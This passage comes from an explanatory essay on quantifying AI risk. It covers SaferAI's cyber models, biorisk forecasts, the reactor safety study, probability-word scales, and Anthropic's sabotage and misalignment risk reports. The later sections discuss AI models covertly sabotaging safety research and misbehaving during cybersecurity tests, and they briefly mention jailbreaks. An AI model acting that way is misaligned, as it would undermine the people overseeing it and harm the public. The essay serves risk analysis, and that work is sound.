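The panel covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialities, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. When SaferAI also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded because the factors are multiplied together, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in places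 more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this may only be because the same model produced all five sets of estimates.

The simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario give these annual losses:

| AI available to the criminals | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
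| Best systems of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A system that can do all the tasks in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million can't be compdirectly compared with the $102 million for a world without AI, because the first is the peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of best estimates. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues instead compare the averages of the distributions, and on that measure the AI systems of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The range in the first row is also nearly 200-fold, so the most likely value is not very informative on its own.

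The two exceptions were espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI lowered the modelled risk. SaferAI gives two reasons. The simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools misleading or slowing down such attackers, and their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those of the starting estimates, which pulled down the average. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from the width and shape of these ranges rather than from any effect of AI on attackers.

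The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs, because AI can write personalized emails and gather information about victims. But neither set of tasks measures persuasion, so the test evidence for this scenario is among the least relevant. The ransomware model has the same problem, because it uses puzzles partly about cryptography as a proxy for skill at negotiating a ransom.

The models also assume that criminals have full access to an AI system's abilities and that defences don't improve in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers and thinks they are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which attacks or steps AI helps most. It also acknowledges that an expected annual loss can hide the risk of rare disasters, and that policymakers may prefer the probability that losses exceed a given amount.

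### Tying a probability to a test result

Far fewer past incidents exist for biological attacks, so estimates rely more on experts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. It also asked 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3% for 2028.

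The institute then asked how that figure would change if AI systems reached certain results in tests. One test was the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Most participants expected this to take until after 2030. When the institute ran the comparison with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts had been wrong about the date by at least five years, but their 1.5% did not depend on the date. Anyone who accepted the median expert's reasoning could replace 0.3% with 1.5% as soon as the result came in. (How far to trust long-range forecasts about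 AI is a separate matter.)

If AI systems match top virologists years early, they are probably also better than expected at planning, coding and much else. The experts may have taken this into account when they gave the 1.5% figure, which isn't an estimate of what the test result would cause.

The institute also asked how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if developers kept the most advanced models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The estimate would not hold for a model that anyone can download, because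 users could remove its safeguards.

A probability of this kind connects the two formats. A developer can say in advance what risk it associates with reaching a threshold, and a reader can then give the verdict a size. Suppose that experts had attached the same figures to the invented biology test, with a risk of 1.5% a year if the model's true ability is above 70 and 0.3% if it is below. A score of 69 meant a 42% chance of being above 70, so the risk is:

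0.42 × 1.5% + 0.58 × 0.3% ≈ 0.8%

The risk is 0.9% at a score of 70 and just under 0.4% at 62. In reality, the risk would not jump at a single level of ability, so SaferAI asks its experts about five levels.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report published by GovAI, links a probability of harm to two results. The first is that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The second is that AI has a significant effect in a study of how attackers would plan and carry out an attack. If both held, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report puts the harm at about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Nearly all of those deaths would fall in the rare years with such an epidemic, which the figures imply would kill around 2 million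 people on average.

An estimate tied to one test can stop holding when another test gives different evidence, as a laboratory trial with 153 participants did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also thought the risk would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. In the earlier study, AI matching virologists on a written test multiplied the median estimate by five. The two questions were different and were asked at different times, but laboratory success seems to be stronger evidence of danger, so it is odd that it raised the estimates less. A policymaker should probably ask for several tests and a probability for each combination of results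 that matters.

### What went wrong with the reactor study

SaferAI points to nuclear power as an industry that moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment. The best-known early attempt, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), shows both what the method can do and how its results can mislead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in October 1975. Its team, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, drew event trees, which trace what might follow an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes.

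The study analyzed two reactors in detail and estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. It predicted that most such accidents would kill few people or none. Its executive summary put a person's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, and compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

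In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of US nuclear power plants, had greatly understated its margins of error. The group couldn't say whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. One difficulty was that safety systems can fail together. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If whatever breaks one always breaks the other, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100. The study sometimes used the geometric mean of two such extremes, which here would be 1 in 1,000, and the reviewers found this arbitrary. The same problem arises in an AI risk model when a single new jailbreak can defeat several safeguards.

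The reviewers also thought the executive summary described the study poorly and made the risk look better established than it was. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable.

The review group nevertheless approved of the method and wanted the Commission to use it more. The study had found that small leaks and human error accounted for much of the risk, while regulators were concentrating on the sudden rupture of large pipes. Two months after the Commission's statement, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had been more useful for identifying what might go wrong than for estimating how often it would. SaferAI's advice to use its models for comparisons, and not for their exact numbers, fits this experience.

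### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

Wider margins of error would have met the reviewers' main complaint about the reactor study. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that probabilities have a more basic problem for the most extreme AI risks, because they mix up randomness with ignorance. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks probability often works well for cyberattacks, which are common enough to count. There is no comparable record for an AI catastrophe, and most of the uncertainty about it is ignorance.

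Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are hidden. You could describe your prospects of rolling a star with any of three numbers:

| Measure | Value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star | 1/6 | One side definitely has a star |
| Probability of a star | 1/3 | One of the three sides you have seen has a star |
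| Plausibility, what is left after the evidence against a star | 4/6 | Only two sides are definitely blank |

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures your ignorance. If you saw every side of the die, the three numbers would be equal.

The probability of 1/3 assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. If each hidden side were equally likely to have a star or be blank, the probability would be 5/12, or 42%. Both assumptions are reasonable. This supports Lohn's point, since the probability depends on an assumption about the hidden sides, while belief and plausibility don't.

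Lohn suggests that experts report three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N), and their ignorance (I). For the die, [C, N, I] is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out I.

Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability. The 2% in the biology example could come from [0.02, 0.98, 0], if the assessor has strong evidence that an attack is unlikely, or from [0.002, 0.098, 0.9], if the assessor knows very little. Plausibility is 2% in the first case and about 90% in the second. A policymaker has reason to relax after the first assessment and to fund more research after the second.

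The triplets can also change what a disagreement appears to be about. In one study, a group worried about human extinction from AI by 2100 put its probability at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief value, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics. They would then agree about the evidence for extinction, but disagree about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

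Giving a policymaker three numbers instead of a single probability also has drawbacks. With a probability of 2% and damage of $1 billion, the expected loss is $20 million, which can be compared with the cost of a safeguard. If the policymaker treats a belief of 0.2% and a plausibility of 90% as lower and upper limits on the probability, the expected loss is anywhere from $2 million to about $900 million. That range is too wide to show whether a $50 million safeguard is worth buying. Lohn also warns that belief and plausibility aren't always valid limits, particularly after someone has combined conflicting sources. A triplet is also harder to compare with a limit on acceptable risk, and a hurried reader could mistake a plausibility of 90% for a forecast.

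Combining experts' judgments is harder still. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no view on the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives a belief of 4.2% and another gives 3%. The combined belief can therefore vary tenfold depending on how the remainder is interpreted and which rule is used, even though neither expert's certainty of a catastrophe has changed. Lohn admits that this is an important shortcoming, and that experts have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities.

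Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An assessor can answer both questions in words, without any triplets. For the invented 2%, the assessor might say that the model scored well on written biology questions, and that nobody has yet tested whether it would help a trained team in a laboratory.

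## Probability words tied to number ranges

An assessor who thinks "2%" sounds too precise can write "very unlikely" instead and tell readers which probabilities the phrase covers. A probability scale is an official list that ties each such phrase to a range of numbers. American and British intelligence agencies each have one, and so does the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The idea goes back to a few American intelligence officers who found that they had been agreeing on phrases but interpreting them differently.

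### "A serious possibility" and "a fair chance"

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked one of the people responsible for the estimate, the historian Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

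Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds of an attack they had in mind when they approved the wording. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled that their answers ranged from 20-80 to 80-20, so one member thought an attack four times as likely to happen as not, and another thought the reverse. This was the twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and Kent wondered how many of the others had been approved despite similar hidden disagreements.

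The second misreading came before the Bay of Pigs landing. Early in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and reported that it had a "fair chance" of success. The general who led the review later told the journalist Peter Wyden that his group had put the chance at about 30%. Officials around President Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. The landing went ahead in April, and Cuban forces defeated the exiles within three days. It's hard to know how much the phrase mattered, because the chiefs had reviewed an earlier version of the plan with a different landing site, and Kennedy had other reasons to go ahead.

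The chiefs' staff could have prevented the misunderstanding by printing the 30%, but the analysts who wrote the Yugoslav estimate would first have had to notice that they disagreed about the odds.

### Kent's table and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, set out to define such phrases. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 percentage points. "Probable" meant 75% (±12 points), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10) and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5).

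Sherman Kent's scheme kept "possible" for important events whose odds analysts could not estimate, and banned adjectives such as "serious" in front of it. He meant the bare word to prompt contingency planning. Analysts have since used similar wording in another sense. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it used "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or even remote event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. Anthropic's "cannot rule out" verdict on Claude Opus 4 was closer to Kent's "possible", but a reader used to the Council's wording might have concluded that the model had probably not reached the threshold.

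Kent called his opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought a writer on such speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and one accused Kent of giving language a bogus precision. They wanted to keep phrases such as "may well", which let a writer hint at the odds when the evidence would not support "probably". They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word. Kent deplored this but admitted it was true.

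Kent's system also faced practical obstacles. Nobody could write readable prose with only five phrases, so Kent accepted synonyms, and the list soon grew too long to print conveniently in every estimate. Junior staff couldn't stop the director of the CIA from adding a new phrase to a draft. Other specialists had their own systems, and interpreters of aerial photographs used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". Kent wasn't entirely consistent either. The table puts "probably not" at 30% and the essay treats "unlikely" as a synonym, but a note to readers defines "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

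Kent also noticed that a true statement could mislead. A 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but an analyst who calls it "unlikely" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. In the same issue of the CIA's journal, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

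The CIA later added an editorial note to Kent's essay, stating that these efforts "did not prevail". The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main products in 1976, and a senior CIA analyst, John McLaughlin, promoted numeric probabilities in the 1990s without lasting success. The attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons provided the decisive push. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate contained unexplained statements of confidence. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to check whether their reports expressed uncertainty properly. A directive on analytic standards followed in 2007, and its 2015 replacement contains the current American scale.

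### The three scales today

That directive is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later amendments deal with training and the official who handles complaints, and do not change the scale. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, called the "probability yardstick". The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). That guidance still appears to be in force, although the IPCC's authors began work on their seventh assessment in December 2025.

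Each scale has seven main bands:

| US, Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
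| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same probability can get a different phrase on each scale. An American analyst would call an event with a 40% chance "unlikely", a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility", and the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not". A policymaker who reads reports from all three can't assume that a word means the same thing in each.

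The American bands touch, so 20% is the top of "very unlikely" and the bottom of "unlikely". Two analysts who estimate 19% and 21% will use different words although they hardly disagree. The gaps between the British bands add up to 30 percentage points. An analyst who thinks the chance is 7% has to choose between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely", and no phrase covers exactly 50%. The gaps probably make neighbouring phrases easier to tell apart, and they discourage arguments over a point or two.

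The IPCC's bands are nested, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the wording that conveys the most information, which should mean the narrowest band that fits. But a reader who sees "unlikely" can't be sure that the authors meant to exclude 1%. Nested bands suit authors who can establish only a limit, for example that the chance is below a third.

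The organisations also disagree about whether to use words at all. The UK government prefers them because most intelligence judgments are not based on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% could look too precise. It chose phrases and ranges to match what an average reader would understand, and experiments can test whether they do. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer to give a range, such as 90–95%, without the official words, whenever there is enough information. The British concern about false precision seems to apply more to single figures than to numbers in general, since "25–35%" is no more precise than "unlikely", which covers the same range on the UK scale. Sorting estimates into bands also loses some accuracy, and researchers can measure this loss using forecasting tournaments.

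### Keeping confidence separate

The British government and the IPCC, like the US agencies, rate confidence separately from likelihood. American analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" would break this rule, and a hurried reader might notice "high" and miss "unlikely". ODNI's directive doesn't define "high" or "low" confidence.

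British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what causes the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. This would be useful in an AI assessment because a policymaker who learns that confidence is low because nobody has run a laboratory trial could fund one.

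The IPCC has the most elaborate system. Its authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine these ratings into one of five confidence levels, which readers should not interpret as a probability. Authors normally give a likelihood only when they have high confidence in it, and they may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Under these rules, the invented 2% chance of a biological attack might get no likelihood, and readers would see only a rough order of magnitude marked "low confidence".

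That rule prevents a weak guess from looking like a finding, but it leaves policymakers without a probability for the least understood risks, which may include the worst ones. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly compensate by urging authors to report on unlikely outcomes with large consequences, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the system inconsistently in the fifth assessment, and that the differences between its separate scales remain unclear.

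### Below one in a hundred

The scales work worst for rare catastrophes. The lowest American band starts at 1%, so a chance of 1 in 100 is "almost no chance" and a chance of 1 in 100,000 has no phrase, though an analyst who must use the official terms would presumably call it "almost no chance" too. On the British scale, both are a "remote chance". The IPCC has a band for 0–1%, but it also covers both.

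For an event that would kill 100,000 people, a 5% chance means 5,000 expected deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance means one. British analysts would call both a "remote chance". Yet they would change their wording if the chance rose from 45% to 55%, even though expected deaths would rise by less than a quarter.

Most of the forecasts in the previous section fall in this blind spot. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched top virologists, but both figures are a "remote chance" on the British scale. The IPCC's wording would change from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely". The rise from 0.1% to 0.6% in GovAI's report on lone terrorists would not change the wording on any scale.

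The scales were designed for intelligence analysts, who rarely need to distinguish between very small probabilities. Analysts mostly deal with questions such as whether a government will invade its neighbour, and they could rarely defend an answer of 1 in 100,000. For most such questions, a policymaker can safely ignore the difference between 1 in 100 and something much smaller.

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts national emergencies into five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. It puts a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25%. The upper limit of each of the three middle bands is about five times its lower limit, so moving up one band means roughly the same proportional increase in likelihood anywhere on the scale.

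These percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but two years for malicious acts. A 2% chance over five years is about 0.4% a year, and a 2% chance over two years is about 1% a year, so a flood and a cyberattack in the same band may differ considerably in yearly risk. Any probability word needs a stated time period, because a risk of 1 in 100 a year is a "remote chance" on the yardstick, but over ten years it grows to nearly 10%, or "highly unlikely".

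The register's lowest band is also very wide. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials could set aside scenarios with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over the next one to two years. If that limit still applies, the lowest band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 500, a 200-fold range. Another document from the Inquiry sets the limit for hazards at 1 in 20,000 over five years. The first document wrongly converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001% instead of 0.001%. It's easy to lose track of so many zeros, which is a good reason to write small chances in the form "1 in 1,000" rather than as percentages.

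Four extra bands would be enough to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 100,000:

| Extra band | As a percentage | Expected deaths if the event would kill 100,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1–1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01–0.1% | 10 to 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001–0.01% | 1 to 10 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 0.001% | Less than 1 |

Adding words to a scale would not help without carefully chosen ranges. The web page *Words of estimative probability* reproduces a scale from a 2014 risk assessment at Imperial College London. The scale goes down to "ludicrously unlikely", between 1 in a trillion and 1 in a billion, but its "rare" band runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, so 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 still get the same word.

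An assessor would also struggle to find four phrases that readers could put in the right order. Few people would guess that "extremely unlikely" can mean up to 5% in an IPCC report while "exceptionally unlikely" means at most 1%. The assessor would have to print the numbers beside the phrases, and the phrases would then add little.

A finer scale also helps only if assessors can place a risk on it. The invented 2% had a range of 0.2% to 16% at best, so an honest assessor would have to name several neighbouring bands. Assessors can use the lowest bands only if they are very confident in their method. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an analysis is badly wrong, and that the risk in that case is 10%. That alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, so the assessor can't justify "below 1 in 100,000" however small the calculated figure is.

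### Official AI assessments that use a scale

The clearest examples come from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber threats. It used the yardstick in January 2024 for NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, which concluded that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over two years. It did so again in May 2025 for NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. A reader can translate that assessment's judgments into numbers:

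| Judgment | Phrase | Range on the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will keep making parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient | Almost certainly | About 95% to just under 100% |
| AI tools will give more groups the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or stay the same | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
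| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |

Translating the words into numbers matters most for the fully automated attacks. Many readers would take "unlikely" to mean they could plan as if these attacks would not happen, but a risk of about 3 in 10 is high enough to prepare for. The missing low bands matter little here, because the NCSC was mostly judging broad trends that were far from rare.

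Precise ranges can't make up for vaguely described events. Five of the six key judgments in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly", and some would be hard to get wrong, such as the judgment that AI will make "elements" of intrusion more effective. The judgment about critical systems is clearer but conditional, and the NCSC gives no probability for the condition. If there were a 60% chance that defences would lag or stay the same, and no danger otherwise, the overall chance would be about 27%, which is "unlikely" on the same scale. The NCSC also published no confidence ratings with these judgments, although the UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* ask analysts to explain the quality of their information and methods as well as the likelihood.

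The UK government doesn't give AI its own rating on the finer scale for national emergencies. It counts AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses such risks by a separate method, though it does consider how AI affects sudden emergencies such as cyberattacks. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The responsible minister replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. That classification makes sense for gradual effects on jobs or public debate, but a sudden loss of control would be the kind of emergency that the likelihood bands were designed for.

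The two main international reviews of AI risk don't appear to have adopted a probability scale. One is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition cautions that experts' views on the likelihood of losing control of AI vary widely. The other is the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July as the first report of a panel that Bengio co-chairs. Its summary warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Kent listed "may" as a synonym for "possible", so on that reading the sentence gives no odds.

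If the UN panel adopted the IPCC's system, policymakers might still get no probability of catastrophe. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC reports those two ratings without a probability. Doing the same would fit the panel's mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and it would tell governments whether experts lack data or are drawing different conclusions from the data they have.

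## What happens when verbal ratings are combined

Official probability scales assign a numeric range to words like "unlikely", so readers can do rough arithmetic with them. AI developers mostly rate risks with words that have no assigned ranges. Since 2025, Anthropic has regularly rated the risk that its models will act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, it set out its argument for the rating as a calculation, but used words instead of numbers for the terms.

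### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, made the first of these assessments as practice for later ones. They called the danger "sabotage", and Anthropic now calls it "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The ratings so far are:

| Date | Main models assessed | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
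| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic's summaries of the first two assessments give no probability for these ratings and no rule for moving from one to another. Bowman and colleagues explained that they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance. In August, Anthropic defined many of its terms, such as "pervasive" and "severe" misalignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through these definitions one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and none of those he discusses defines "low" or "unlikely".

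The closest thing to a rule is a pair of examples in Anthropic's February report. The company would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work. It would consider such sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 seems to have been between these two cases, so the examples don't determine its rating.

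Anthropic was more exact about the size of the harm. It was mainly concerned with sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. But without a number for the chance of such sabotage, readers can't check the company's conclusion that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test".

Anthropic has also used "low" in two ways. In February it rated three of four dangers "very low", two of them "very low but not negligible", and then described the risks from all four as "low". That use of "low" included "very low", much as the IPCC's "unlikely" includes "very unlikely". In August, Anthropic used "low" for a level of risk above "very low".

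Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the new rating to "increased uncertainty" after companies disclosed incidents in which models had behaved badly during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change as a rise in the company's estimate of the risk. Most news coverage led with the change, although The Next Web considered the section on chemical and biological weapons the most serious part of the report.

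Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an assessor thinks the risk is 0.1% if the argument for a model's safety is sound and 5% if it isn't. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 0.6%. If new incidents raise that chance to 20%, the overall risk rises to about 1.1%, even though the two original estimates haven't changed. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether Anthropic found more evidence of danger or lost confidence in its evidence of safety. In February, the company had stated its uncertainty separately for one danger, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, which it rated "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

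The rating stayed at "low" for the next two models, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's November risk update a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. But readers can't tell from two "low" ratings whether the risk went up or down.

### The August argument as a calculation

Anthropic's August report defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that is left after mitigation. The argument divides the total into three parts:

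total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately

Covered risk comes from misalignment that nobody intended, acting through one of eight pathways, such as undermining safety research or decisions in governments. Anthropic divides it again, into three kinds of misalignment. The first is known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists. The other two are unknown. Pervasive misalignment would appear in so many situations that training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear in few enough for testers to miss it. For each kind, the calculation is:

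risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

Anthropic's claims supply these words for the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation of catastrophic harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely" to exist | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low" | "Likely" |

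Anthropic concludes from these claims that covered risk is very low, but rates it "low" because of the added uncertainty. Mowshowitz accepts that the equations are true, since they only divide a total into parts that don't overlap. He doubts they are useful when nobody knows how to measure the parts.

Some of the ratings also don't describe the quantity the formula needs. It needs the share of harm left after mitigation, but "likely to be mitigated" gives the chance that mitigation works. If mitigation either works completely or fails completely, a reader can subtract that chance from 100% to get the expected share left. On the US intelligence scale, "likely" means 55–80%, which would leave 20–45% of the expected harm. None of the main claims addresses how much harm pervasive misalignment would do if it existed, which could be the largest factor.

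Verbal ratings are also hard to add together. The 2025 pilot covered nine pathways, with arguments that each contributed little risk. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, the total would be nearly 1 in 100. Someone might reasonably call each pathway's risk "very low" but hesitate to use the same words for the total. Mowshowitz points out a similar difficulty in the August report. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", so the total could not have been "very low" even if every other part had been.

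### Why words do not multiply

Anthropic hasn't said that it uses the US scale, but the scale can illustrate the problem. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent steps, and an assessor calls each one "unlikely", which means 20–45%. The chance that all three happen is between:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.8%

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 9.1%

The top of the range is 2.25 times the bottom for each step, but more than eleven times the bottom for all three combined. On the same scale, 9.1% is "very unlikely" and 0.8% is too small to have a phrase. A reader who knows only that there were three "unlikely" steps can't tell which description is right. If the words have no numeric ranges, the reader can't even calculate the limits.

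As with the reactor pumps, the result also depends on whether the steps are independent. If they always happen together, the chance of all three is the same as the chance of one, or 20–45%. If they never all happen together, it is zero. For example, if three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 2.7%. That chance rises to about 20% if there is a 20% chance that a shared weakness defeats all three and each otherwise fails independently 12.5% of the time, even though each safeguard still has a 30% chance of failing overall.

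The claims in Anthropic's argument may share a weakness of this kind. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving covertly. According to Mowshowitz, the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

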